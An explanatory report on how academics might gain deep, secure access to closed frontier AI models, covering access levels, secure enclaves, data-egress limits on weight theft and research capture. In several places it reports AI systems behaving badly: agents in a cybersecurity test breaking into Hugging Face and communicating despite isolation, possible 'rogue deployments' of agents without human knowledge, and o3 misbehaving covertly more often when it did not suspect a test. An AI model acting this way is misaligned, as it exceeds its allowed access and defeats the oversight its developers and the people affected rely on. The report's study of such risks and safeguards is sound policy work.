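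Before publishing the data, Anthropic tested the privacy risk by giving a team at Imperial College London the clusters, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. The team could not identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description contained phrases particular to that software. Anthropic plans to require many more users per cluster, which should make such links rarer but will also hide uncommon behaviour that an alignment researcher might most want to find.

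The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, so Anthropic is still working out whether it can expand the pilot. Interested researchers can fill in a form, but the company has not promised a second round. Anyone can download the clusters from the three studies.

### Outsiders with access close to that of staff

In a few cases, outside safety researchers have worked with much the same models or information as a company's employees. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, became a contractor at Anthropic to get employee-level access to its models. He was studying whether Claude 3 Opus would scheme against its developers, and had done most of the work at Redwood. He remained at Redwood, but had to keep Anthropic's information confidential.

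METR had wider access in early 2026, through a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It tested each company's most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. The companies also told it how their staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

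The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, unlike in some earlier arrangements. But they could remove their own non-public information, and any company could have withdrawn without METR announcing the withdrawal. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

In a third case, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff members and Greenblatt work at its offices for a total of six days to investigate what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

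In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited o3's chain of thought as well as reading it, to test whether the model behaved better when it suspected a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing these suspicions from the text raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing the text the model was generating did not require access to its activations.

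All these people worked for specialist non-profits. A university group would probably struggle to get the same terms without an existing relationship with a company, or staff who could drop other work at short notice.

### Can academics study a closed model's activations?

No published study shows academics reading or directly altering a closed frontier model's activations. In 2023 OpenAI let a few academics, including Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Kang, fine-tune GPT-4. They could see how its answers changed, but not its weights or activations.

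Anthropic's Beta Steering API, an experimental service from 2024, is the closest any company is known to have come to this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* describes it as an offer to developers. Selected users could turn some of Claude's internal features up or down. Anthropic's own study confirms that this kind of steering changes the model's internal state. Users were therefore altering activations, but only in directions Anthropic had selected, and the offer did not include reading the activations.

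The terms would also have made serious research difficult. Anthropic could withdraw access at any time and for any reason, which might leave a group unable to repeat its own experiment. Users had to agree not to use steering to bypass Claude's ethical training, so they could not have tested whether turning up a particular feature disabled the model's safeguards. No academic study is known to have used the service.

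Companies can find evidence in their models that outside researchers cannot. Apollo Research cites a test in which Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested. The model's output mentioned this suspicion in 0.8% of cases, but Anthropic found signs of unspoken suspicion in 6.5% by using probes and a tool that describes activations in words. An academic with API credits could have studied only the cases in which the output mentioned the suspicion.

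Apollo Research wants companies to give outside evaluators activations, fine-tuning access and the steering tools that their own staff use in safety tests. Companies have refused to open up internal computations for fear of exposing trade secrets, according to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper that proposes technical safeguards to address that concern. Apollo's request covers organisations that evaluate models for companies or governments, so university groups with their own research questions would still need a separate arrangement for access even if companies agreed to it.

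## How can a closed model be studied from outside without its weights leaking?

A company can keep a model on its own guarded machines, run researchers' experiments there and let only small results out. This would permit most interpretability work, and NDIF already does something similar with open models. Limits on outgoing data can make copying the weights very slow. Hiding the model's design from researchers who examine its activations is harder, and the company would also need staff to support projects that last months or years. No company is yet known to offer academics such a service for a closed frontier model.

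### What companies fear

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts to list seven categories of security risk in letting outsiders test closed models: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, removal of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google.

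An academic project raises most of these risks in one of four forms:

| Fear | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A thief could run the model without payment, monitoring or safeguards | Does not apply, because anyone can download the weights |
| Disclosure of design secrets | Covers the model's size, architecture and training methods | Size and architecture are public, but training methods may not be |
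| Misuse without safeguards | Serious for versions that answer any request | Users can already remove the safeguards themselves |
| Leaks between users | One group could see another's prompts or results | The same, if the groups share a service |

A shared service for open models therefore has less to protect, but it must still keep unpublished experiments private and stop any one user from tampering with the copy of the model that everyone uses.

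Design secrets are hard to protect because they can leak through ordinary outputs. Tinfoil (2026), a company with a commercial interest in AI security, writes that even the file size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outsiders can work out parts of a model's architecture from log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.

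The method uses basic linear algebra. A model's last step multiplies a list of d numbers, where d is its width, by a fixed matrix W to produce a score for each of V possible tokens:

z = Wh

Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384 and about 128,000 possible tokens. Each output is a list with one score per token, and every list is a combination of the same 16,384 columns of the output matrix W. Someone who collects 20,000 full outputs will find only about 16,384 independent ones, which reveals the width. Converting the scores to log-probabilities shifts every score in an output by the same amount, which adds at most one to the count. A company can make the calculation harder by returning only the few highest scores.

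A researcher with white-box access doesn't have to calculate a model's width, because they can download one activation vector and count its numbers. A company that wants to keep the width secret would have to return something less direct, such as the score from a probe.

### Running the experiment beside the model

Structured access means using a model through a controlled interface without having its weights. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what outside researchers would need from such an interface. Its taxonomy separates sampling a model's outputs, inspecting the model, fine-tuning it and modifying it. A company could, for example, let a group read activations without letting it fine-tune the model.

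NDIF has shown that the basic arrangement works, but a closed model would need tighter rules. The interface would have to block requests for weights, limit how much data each user could take out, and check that users' code couldn't reach the rest of the company's network.

With those rules in place, a group could still do activation patching, train probes and steer the model. The group could also fine-tune the model if the company kept the altered weights on its own machines. But fine-tuning is riskier for the public, because fairly few examples can train a model to ignore its safeguards.

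The main drawback for researchers is lost flexibility. An interface with a fixed menu of operations is easier to secure than one that accepts any code, but a group that invents a new method has to wait for the company to add it. Interpretability methods change quickly, so the menu could lack an important operation within a year.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's operators cannot read it. It could hide the weights from researchers and the researchers' test prompts from the company. Hiding the prompts matters to alignment groups because a company that saw them could train its next model to pass the test.

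Enclaves also support attestation, in which the processor produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. The researcher compares this record with the software both sides agreed on, and a match is good evidence that nobody swapped the program.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* combines three parts: an enclave that holds the model, a standard interface that lets evaluators measure what happens inside the model without seeing its raw weights, and a component that checks and limits everything that leaves. The system can be deployed in three ways, which differ in whom the participants have to trust. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested. An interpretability group would depend on that interface.

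Charnock and colleagues caution that privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Being online together is manageable for a one-week test, but it would be a nuisance for a doctoral student who wants to run a short experiment, think about the result for two days and then run another. The company and the university could agree on fixed sessions, say two afternoons a week, but the student would then have to wait between experiments, which is what makes batch queues so frustrating for interpretability work.

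### On-site work, vetting and contracts

Researchers can also study the model on site. Apollo Research suggests that evaluators could examine weights in a secure room, as people with security clearances read classified documents. A well-designed room would let a group do almost anything the company's own staff can do, because the data would never leave the building.

During a six-day visit to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood investigators received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and unusually high limits on their use of models to analyse them. They took no payment for the assessment, in line with METR's policy. But they were answering seven agreed questions about a past event. Interpretability projects often start without a fixed list of questions, and few academics could spend months in another city working out what to ask.

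Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that a company show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If information is too sensitive even for that, they suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise it. Anthropic used this approach to study user conversations and had trouble with badly worded questions. The same problem would probably arise if Claude summarised internal documents.

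Charnock and colleagues list many ordinary precautions from other industries. A company can create accounts that expire automatically, give each person only the access their job requires, divide sensitive duties between several people, and log which files everyone opens and what they do with them. It can also screen visitors, escort them around the building and ban wireless connections on their computers.

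Contracts and logs deter leaks and help a company investigate them, but they cannot retrieve weights that someone has already copied. They work best alongside a technical limit that slows copying enough that the company has time to notice. The company can also see from the logs what a research group is testing, so academics have reason to ask who can read them.

### What a limit of 1 GB a day would do

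Suppose a company has a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with 810 GB of weights, and limits an outside group to downloading 1 GB of data a day. Copying the weights would take 810 days, or a little over two years. By then the company would probably have replaced the model, and someone might well have noticed the steady downloads.

The same limit would seriously hinder legitimate research. One layer's activations for a million tokens total 33 GB, so they would take 33 days to leave the server.

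| What leaves the server | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at two bytes each | 810 GB | 2.2 years |
| Weights compressed to half a byte each | 203 GB | 6.7 months |
| Activations at one layer for a million tokens | 33 GB | 33 days |
| Activations at all 126 layers for a million tokens | 4,129 GB | 11 years |
| A dictionary of 131,072 features for one layer | 8.6 GB | 9 days |
| One probe score for each of a million tokens | 2 MB | 0.2% of one day's limit |
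| A trained probe | 33 KB | 0.003% of one day's limit |

Raising the limit does not remove the conflict, because it speeds up copying of the activations and the weights by the same factor. At 33 GB a day, the group would have its activations in one day, but a thief could copy the weights in about 25.

The limit has to apply jointly to everyone who might be working together. Ten people with 1 GB a day each could copy the weights in 81 days. If the interface lets users run code on the weights, a thief who accepts slightly worse performance can also compress them first.

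A limit on activations is necessary even if the interface never releases weights directly. Much of a layer's computation is matrix multiplication, so a person who collects enough inputs and outputs from one multiplication can solve for the matrix. Recovering the whole model this way would require extracting about as much information as the weights contain, so it could not be done faster than the limit allows.

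Limiting how much data can leave each day works better for larger models. At two bytes per weight, a closed model with 3 trillion parameters would take more than 16 years to copy at 1 GB a day. The size of one layer's activations grows only with the model's width, which increases much more slowly than the number of weights. As models get larger, the time needed to steal the weights would therefore increase faster than the time researchers need to export activations.

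But a daily limit does little to prevent imitation. A gigabyte holds about 250 million tokens of text, and a competitor could train its own model on the answers. Companies already face this risk from paying customers, so they would need the same protections for researchers, such as request limits and monitoring for unusual patterns.

### Computing results on the server

Most researchers do not need to download 33 GB of activations. A group testing a lie-detection probe, for example, wants to know how well the probe separates true statements from false ones. If the group trains the probe on the server, it can download a score for every token using only 0.2% of one day's limit. It could also download the probe itself, which is about 16,000 numbers for a model of this width.

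Strange results are harder to investigate on a remote server, because each new idea means another request. Researchers who have the activations on their own disk can plot them, look for mistakes and try analyses they hadn't planned. A reasonable compromise would be to let a group download a small random sample, such as 20,000 tokens. One layer's activations for these would be 0.66 GB, which fits within one day's limit and is enough for many sanity checks.

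Researchers must also trust the company to run their code faithfully. The company could load the wrong version of the model or introduce a bug by mistake, or it could deliberately run the test on a model that behaves better than the one it sells. In either case, the researchers would receive plausible numbers and have no raw data to check them against.

A group can catch some of these problems with little effort. It can first run its code on an open model and compare the server's results with its own. It can also send the closed model the same prompts through the company's public interface and check whether the answers agree, though commercial services don't always give the same answer twice. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that where companies provide output probabilities at all, the way they calculate them is neither transparent nor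 deterministic.

Attestation provides stronger evidence. A processor can sign a fingerprint of the weights it loaded, and the group can check that the fingerprint stays the same between experiments. But someone independent still has to confirm that the model the company's customers use has the same fingerprint. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits and consider the top two technically and organisationally infeasible for now. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. An academic who studies a closed model therefore has to accept some uncertainty about which model it was.

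### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to describe the access outside evaluators get when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it before release, including saved training checkpoints and versions without safeguards. Read its chain of thought. Turn safety filters on and off. | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
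| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune it on their own data. Change how it picks each word. See log-probabilities and the safety filters' responses. | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change activations. Use gradients. Fine-tune it with their own training objective. Inspect the safety filters directly. | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

The levels also specify what information the company provides. At AL1, it provides basics such as the model's hidden instructions and the topics it excluded from the training data. At AL3, it provides a detailed breakdown of the data and full reports of its internal tests.

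The last column refers to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the Code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code does not define the term, but says it may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues matched their levels to these standards based on their own interpretation, which the EU has not adopted. They also warn that meeting one of the first two standards may not be enough to comply.

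The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now without serious security risks. They found no case in which outside evaluators had tried AL3's white-box access on a closed model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* also reports no known case of a closed-model developer providing internal states.

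The published definitions do not quite agree on the boundary between AL2 and AL3, which matters a great deal to interpretability researchers. Charnock and colleagues classify reading some activations as grey-box access, but their list for AL2 leaves activations out. Hurel and colleagues, who use the same three levels, put partial access to selected activations at AL2. A company and a university could both agree to "AL2" and later discover that they disagreed about whether it included the activation access the university needed.

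### How far evaluators' rules suit academics

The access levels fit the work of an evaluator who tests a model for dangerous capabilities shortly before release and reports to the company, which can use the results to decide whether to release it. Four weeks is generous for that work by current standards, but an academic group may need longer than that just to learn the interface. A typical interpretability project also involves dead ends, a first draft, and reviewers who ask for new experiments six months later.

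Academics need the company to keep one version of the model available long after customers have moved to newer ones. Charnock and colleagues support stable access because it lets others repeat an evaluation. For universities, it is nearly a requirement for doing the work, since a student cannot finish a thesis on a model that is withdrawn halfway through.

Academic researchers also need the right to publish. A confidential report can be useful to a company or regulator, but a doctoral student has to submit a public thesis. An academic contract could reasonably start from the four grounds for review in Anthropic's pilot with outside groups. It would also need to specify in advance which measurements of the model's internals are confidential, because an interpretability paper consists largely of such measurements. A paper that omits the layer numbers and the model's width may still be publishable,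 but other groups will find it hard to build on.

Some of the precautions are awkward for universities, which are more open than evaluation firms. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. This worry applies more strongly to academics, because they give talks, share code and train students who often take jobs at rival companies. Screening is also harder because a research group's membership changes every year.

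Academics are easier to accommodate in one respect, though, because they rarely need a model before its release. A company could offer them deep access to a model it has already retired. The weights would be worth less to a thief, and the model's capabilities would add little to what attackers can get elsewhere. Its design might still be sensitive if newer models use the same ideas. Academics would also be studying a system a year or two old, but this would still be a big improvement for the many who now work with much weaker models.

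European law may offer another route. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the EU's AI Office can require access to general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. A professor could be one of those experts, but they would be answering the Office's questions, and companies are reluctant to open their models to a regulator.

### Nationality, residence and sensitive data

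The public machines that might host such work restrict who can use them. Many of the rules, such as those of NAIRR and NDIF, concern where a researcher or a collaborator works, and partly reflect who funds the machines rather than security alone. Rules about nationality, such as those for a few NAIRR machines and the Energy Department's vetting of foreign nationals, usually exist only for security.

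Both kinds of rule can affect a group with members from several countries. If only two of its five members can get accounts, those two have to run everyone's experiments, and sharing a password would be a serious breach. It is better to check each member's eligibility before writing the proposal than to redesign the project after winning the allocation.

Some public machines also have protected areas for sensitive data. The NAIRR pilot began with a branch called NAIRR Secure, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, for research that needs extra privacy and security, such as work on health records. It was designed to protect data that researchers bring to the machine rather than a company's weights, but both require the operator to vet users, keep the sensitive files inside and check what leaves. A centre that already does this for medical records would be better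 prepared to host a model if a company agreed to place one there, as OpenAI did for government scientists at Los Alamos.

Protected areas could be useful to alignment researchers even without a closed model. They could hold private chatbot conversations, or a collection of prompts that defeat current models' safeguards, which a responsible group would not want to leave on an ordinary shared disk.

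### Export controls can end access overnight

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

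Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government withdrew the restrictions on June 30. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the letter stated that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports, "including deemed export". Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export, so giving it to an Iranian or French doctoral student in Boston can count as an export.

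An eighteen-day interruption is short for most research, but bad for a group with a deadline. The longer-term effect may be more paperwork. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. If companies start asking universities for this information, research groups of mixed nationality will face the same difficulties with commercial models that they already face at some national laboratories.

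Anthropic understood that the government had acted because of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen the technique and said it exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. This is a problem for safety researchers, whose job includes finding and reporting such techniques. If a narrow finding can shut down a model for everyone, a company has one more reason to be careful about whom it gives access to.

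Open weights are less exposed to this kind of interruption because a government can restrict new downloads but cannot disable copies that universities already hold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. It still advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

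The damage to research seems to have been small, but the incident shows how much of the field depends on one platform. University groups download weights from Hugging Face and load them with its software, and NDIF uses the platform to check users' permissions. If an attacker had altered a popular model there, hundreds of groups could have unknowingly built experiments on the altered version, which would have been especially harmful for researchers who look for hidden behaviours in models.

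Groups can reduce this risk by recording a fingerprint of the weights when they start a project and checking it before each major experiment. They can also keep a copy somewhere else, which for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $16 a month at $20 per terabyte, and give each access token only the permissions it needs. National computing centres could help by keeping verified copies of the most studied models.

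The incident also shows how isolation can fail when users share a system. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a system they all used. A shared inference service similarly separates its users' experiments, but those users still share components such as storage and software packages. Operators therefore have to test whether one user's run can affect another's numbers and also check everything else the users share, particularly now that some users may be AI agents running experiments for a research group.

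### Does deeper access endanger the public?

The first argument against deeper access is that nobody can undo a leak. A thief who copied the weights of a leading model could remove its safeguards and use it indefinitely, and the company could not monitor or stop them. Every additional person with access is another target for hackers and foreign intelligence services, and universities are not known for strict security. A researcher might also abuse the access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a version of the model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack.

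Advocates of deeper access reply that weak scrutiny is also dangerous, because harmful behaviour can go unnoticed until millions of people use the model. According to Apollo Research, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adapt their behaviour, which makes tests based only on outputs less reliable. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are also unreliable for finding backdoors, and that methods using a model's internals can uncover harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting misses. The first recommendation on the web page for RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

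Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Its staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

Both sides have a point, but they are often talking about different kinds of access. A version of the model that answers any request could directly help someone build a weapon or attack a network. Activations from a thousand ordinary conversations might reveal something about the model's design, which would hurt the company commercially, but they would be of little use to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues rate white-box access as the riskiest level largely because it makes reverse engineering easier. For most interpretability work on a guarded server, the public would be at risk mainly if the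 weights got out, and a strict limit on outgoing data directly addresses that risk.

There is still little evidence on the benefits or risks of white-box access to closed models. The studies that show the value of white-box testing used open models, and closed models may differ. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but there has been no white-box pilot on a closed model, so there is no track record to check. A company could start one with a retired model, a 1 GB daily limit and a handful of university groups. Both the findings and any security problems would be informative.

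## Who controls the research agenda when others own the infrastructure?

Suppliers of computing time, models and data can influence research without censoring anyone. Companies and governments have both chosen projects, restricted methods and withdrawn resources that researchers relied on. There is much less evidence that this has changed what AI researchers conclude, mainly because hardly anyone has measured it. NAIRR and NDIF leave researchers fairly free to choose and publish their own work, but neither can guarantee that its resources will still be available in a few years.

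### Six routes to capture

Capture is a state in which those who supply resources shape what researchers study, find or publish, with or without explicit censorship. It can happen in at least six ways:

| Route | Case involving a company | Case involving a government |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of projects | Anthropic picked the three groups for its Insights pilot without an open competition | UKRI's 2026 call favoured six fields and did not list alignment |
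| Limits on method | Users of Anthropic's steering service had to agree not to bypass Claude's ethical training | Singapore's AI safety institute supplied the scoring rules for tasks that Kenya's institute had designed |
| Review before publication | Some assessors needed OpenAI's written approval for their papers | None known for unclassified academic work |
| Withdrawal of access | Amazon, Google and Nvidia paused their cloud offers to NAIRR | Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network, which cut off several projects |
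| Hiring | More than 35% of past Anthropic fellows joined the company | None known |
| Dependence on one supplier's tools | Papers on Google's BERT model more than tripled in two years | None known |

Most of these cases show influence but fall short of capture. Nobody has shown, for example, that a fellow softened a finding in the hope of a job. This would be hard to detect, but many researchers could be tempted. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, cite an earlier study which found that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry.

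Dependence on a company's tools can begin when the company gives them away. Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018, and it soon became a standard object of study. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 65 papers that used or studied BERT models at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, about 3% of the total. Companies also benefit from this attention. Linåker and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg explaining that Llama improves as more people use it. Gemma Scope probably has a similar effect in interpretability, because a group that needs ready-made dictionaries of features has a good reason to study Gemma.

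A supplier can also shift a field's findings without changing any researcher's views. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, point out that companies may support scientists whose topics and methods tend to produce results the companies like. Suppose ten groups study flattery in chatbots, and each writes two papers a year. Five use a method that usually finds little flattery, and the other five use one that usually finds a lot. If a company gives the first five enough credits to write six papers each, three-quarters of the papers will use the method that usually finds little, even if every paper is honest.

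### What happened when Meta let academics in

The best-documented case comes from social media research. In 2020 Meta worked with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. In one experiment, some users deactivated their accounts. In others, users saw posts in chronological order or stopped seeing reshared posts. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

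The academics tried hard to protect their independence. Meta covered the research costs, but the academics took no money from it themselves, and they registered their plans in advance. The lead academic authors had final control over the text and publication, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur and sat in on 350 online meetings.

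Wagner described several limits in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023):

- **Data:** The academics never had users' raw data on their own computers. They could check code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen.
- **Methods:** They could test existing options, such as a chronological feed, but Meta did not let them invent new features to see whether these reduced polarisation.
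- **Information:** One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.
- **Order of work:** Meta recommended finishing the experiments first. Its researchers had expected these to show the smallest effects, and the early headlines duly suggested that Facebook was not to blame. But the experiments were also the easiest part to analyse.

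Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not want future projects to copy the arrangement. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) quotes his verdict that "independence by permission is not independent at all".

Meta said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence" (Meta, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, 2023). Two of the participants, González-Bailón and Lazer, agree in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025) that companies have too much power over data, but they "strongly disagree" that the researchers gave Meta control over how they coded their variables. They were responding to critics other than Wagner.

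*Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes academics' findings harder to replicate. Its more serious objection is that Meta used emergency "break glass" measures, which changed its algorithm to reduce polarisation, while the project was collecting data, and that the original papers did not explicitly mention this. If so, the experiments may have compared a chronological feed with an unusually calm version of the normal one.

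Control over publication could not have prevented that. The equivalent in AI research would be a company adjusting its model during a study, which is one reason to check that the model's fingerprint stays the same between experiments.

Permission to use data can also expire after the work is finished. The American National Election Studies holds Facebook data from a separate 2020 survey under a temporary agreement with Meta (ANES, 2023). The agreement should expire by January 23, 2031, and the data are then subject to removal. Anyone who wants to check the analyses may have to do so before then.

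Social Science One's earlier project with Facebook had a safeguard that AI researchers could copy. According to its *Facebook Project FAQ*, foundations paid the academics, and Facebook could reject proposals or papers only if they broke the law or endangered users' privacy. The commission running the project had to report publicly if Facebook withheld relevant data. In METR's 2026 pilot with four AI companies, by contrast, any company could have withdrawn without METR announcing it.

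### Who controls the tests, and who controls the machines

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, ask a similar question about AI testing. Their framework has four dimensions:

- **Power** covers who designs a test ("design authority") and who controls the computers, data, funding and models it needs ("infrastructure authority").
- **Access** covers the terms on which evaluators can use those resources, and for how long.
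- **Adequacy** is about whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the system.
- **Independence** is about whether evaluators can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and carry on without anyone else's approval.

They applied it to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025:

| Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
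|---|---|---|---|
| External | External | 3 | None in one project, not assessed in two |
| Partly African | External | 1 | Minimal |
| African-led | External | 3 | Partial |
| African-led | Partly African | 1 | Partial |
| African-led | African-led | 2 | High |
| African-led | None used | 2 | Assessed only for their written analysis |

Uhura, a test of science knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, is a partly independent project. The Masakhane research community designed it but ran it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic through their commercial interfaces. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team published its findings, but it had only black-box access, which the companies could have ended.

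Independence did not always require much hardware. Sunbird AI in Uganda, which scored "high", used about 20 GPU hours for its speech recognition study, less than a tenth of what the model-organism study used. A foundation grant paid for those hours. A Barcelona team used ultrasound scans from five African countries and trained its model on a single consumer graphics card. The African hospitals could probably have obtained such a card, but they had no part in the design or analysis.

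Adan and colleagues also examined three joint exercises that an international network of government AI safety institutes published in 2024 and 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the third, Kenya's institute designed ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya had little control over scoring where its language skills would have been most useful. National wealth does not fully explain this division of work, because there is no record of Canada running any models either.

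Their main finding is that design authority without infrastructure authority never gave a team more than partial independence. They acknowledge that the sample is small and comes from public documents, which may leave out some of what participants did, and that their definitions partly build in the link between infrastructure and independence.

The problem is larger than they concede, because their coding rules define partial independence as controlling design and publication while relying on infrastructure that someone can withdraw. Such a team could not have scored "high", however freely it worked. The rules also count a foundation grant as the team's own resource but company credits as only partly so, although both run out. None of the twelve case descriptions mentions a supplier suppressing a result. The framework is therefore more useful as a checklist for negotiating access than as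 evidence that dependence distorts findings.

### Does a national resource free researchers from companies?

Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, made the best-known argument about dependence in her 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture*. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, researchers who rely on industry's infrastructure face pressure to avoid findings that might make them lose future access, even if nobody censors them.

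AI Now, which studies the power of technology companies, and the research institute Data & Society made a related criticism of NAIRR that year, while a federal task force was still planning it. They argued that a national resource built on commercial cloud services would entrench the companies it was supposed to make researchers less dependent on. Public money would go to the largest suppliers, and new researchers would learn to work with their products.

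NAIRR has only partly worked out that way. NSF combined federal machines with company donations rather than handing the programme to one large cloud provider. If the pilot's April 2025 counts cover all 350 projects that NSF had approved by then, about three-quarters had some government-supported computing and 84 relied on industry alone.

The criticism still has some force. Donor companies have staff on the committee that allocates resources. The newer public machines use Nvidia's chips, so buying more of them strengthens a dominant supplier. Free use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may draw researchers towards those models.

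Another risk, besides entrenchment, is that donated access may stop. Researchers who had built their work around the paused cloud offers may have had to move it. A paid contract can require a supplier to give notice, but a donor may have no obligation to researchers.

Whittaker's argument is harder to test because a researcher who drops an awkward project leaves no record, and NAIRR's published project list contains only successful proposals. An anonymous survey could show whether applicants had avoided a topic because a supplier might object, and whether this was more common among those who used company resources than among those who used only public machines. NAIRR's option of hiding a proposal from company partners should slightly reduce the pressure to avoid such topics.

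### Governments have agendas too

Public funding changes who influences the research agenda. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments direct computing time to research industry neglects, listing the scrutiny and interpretability of large models first. UKRI's 2026 call and the Genesis Mission instead put their governments' priorities first. Alignment researchers can apply to either by describing their work differently, but a project reshaped to fit a funding call may end up answering a different question.

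Priorities can also change with an election. NAIRR continued after the change of president in 2025, and its new focus areas probably helped interpretability researchers. But in April 2025 NSF cancelled hundreds of research grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including many on misinformation. Courts later ordered the government to restore some grants. NSF also funds NDIF and runs NAIRR, so a similar decision could affect the services that interpretability groups use every day.

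Government influence is usually easier to see than company influence. UKRI published its priorities and scoring rules before anyone applied, and American researchers could challenge cancelled grants in court. A company can decline a request for access without giving a reason. But one agency's decision can affect a whole country's researchers at once, whereas a group that loses OpenAI's support may still get help from Google. Groups that draw on both public and private sources are safer than those that rely on only one.

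### Has industry money changed topics or conclusions?

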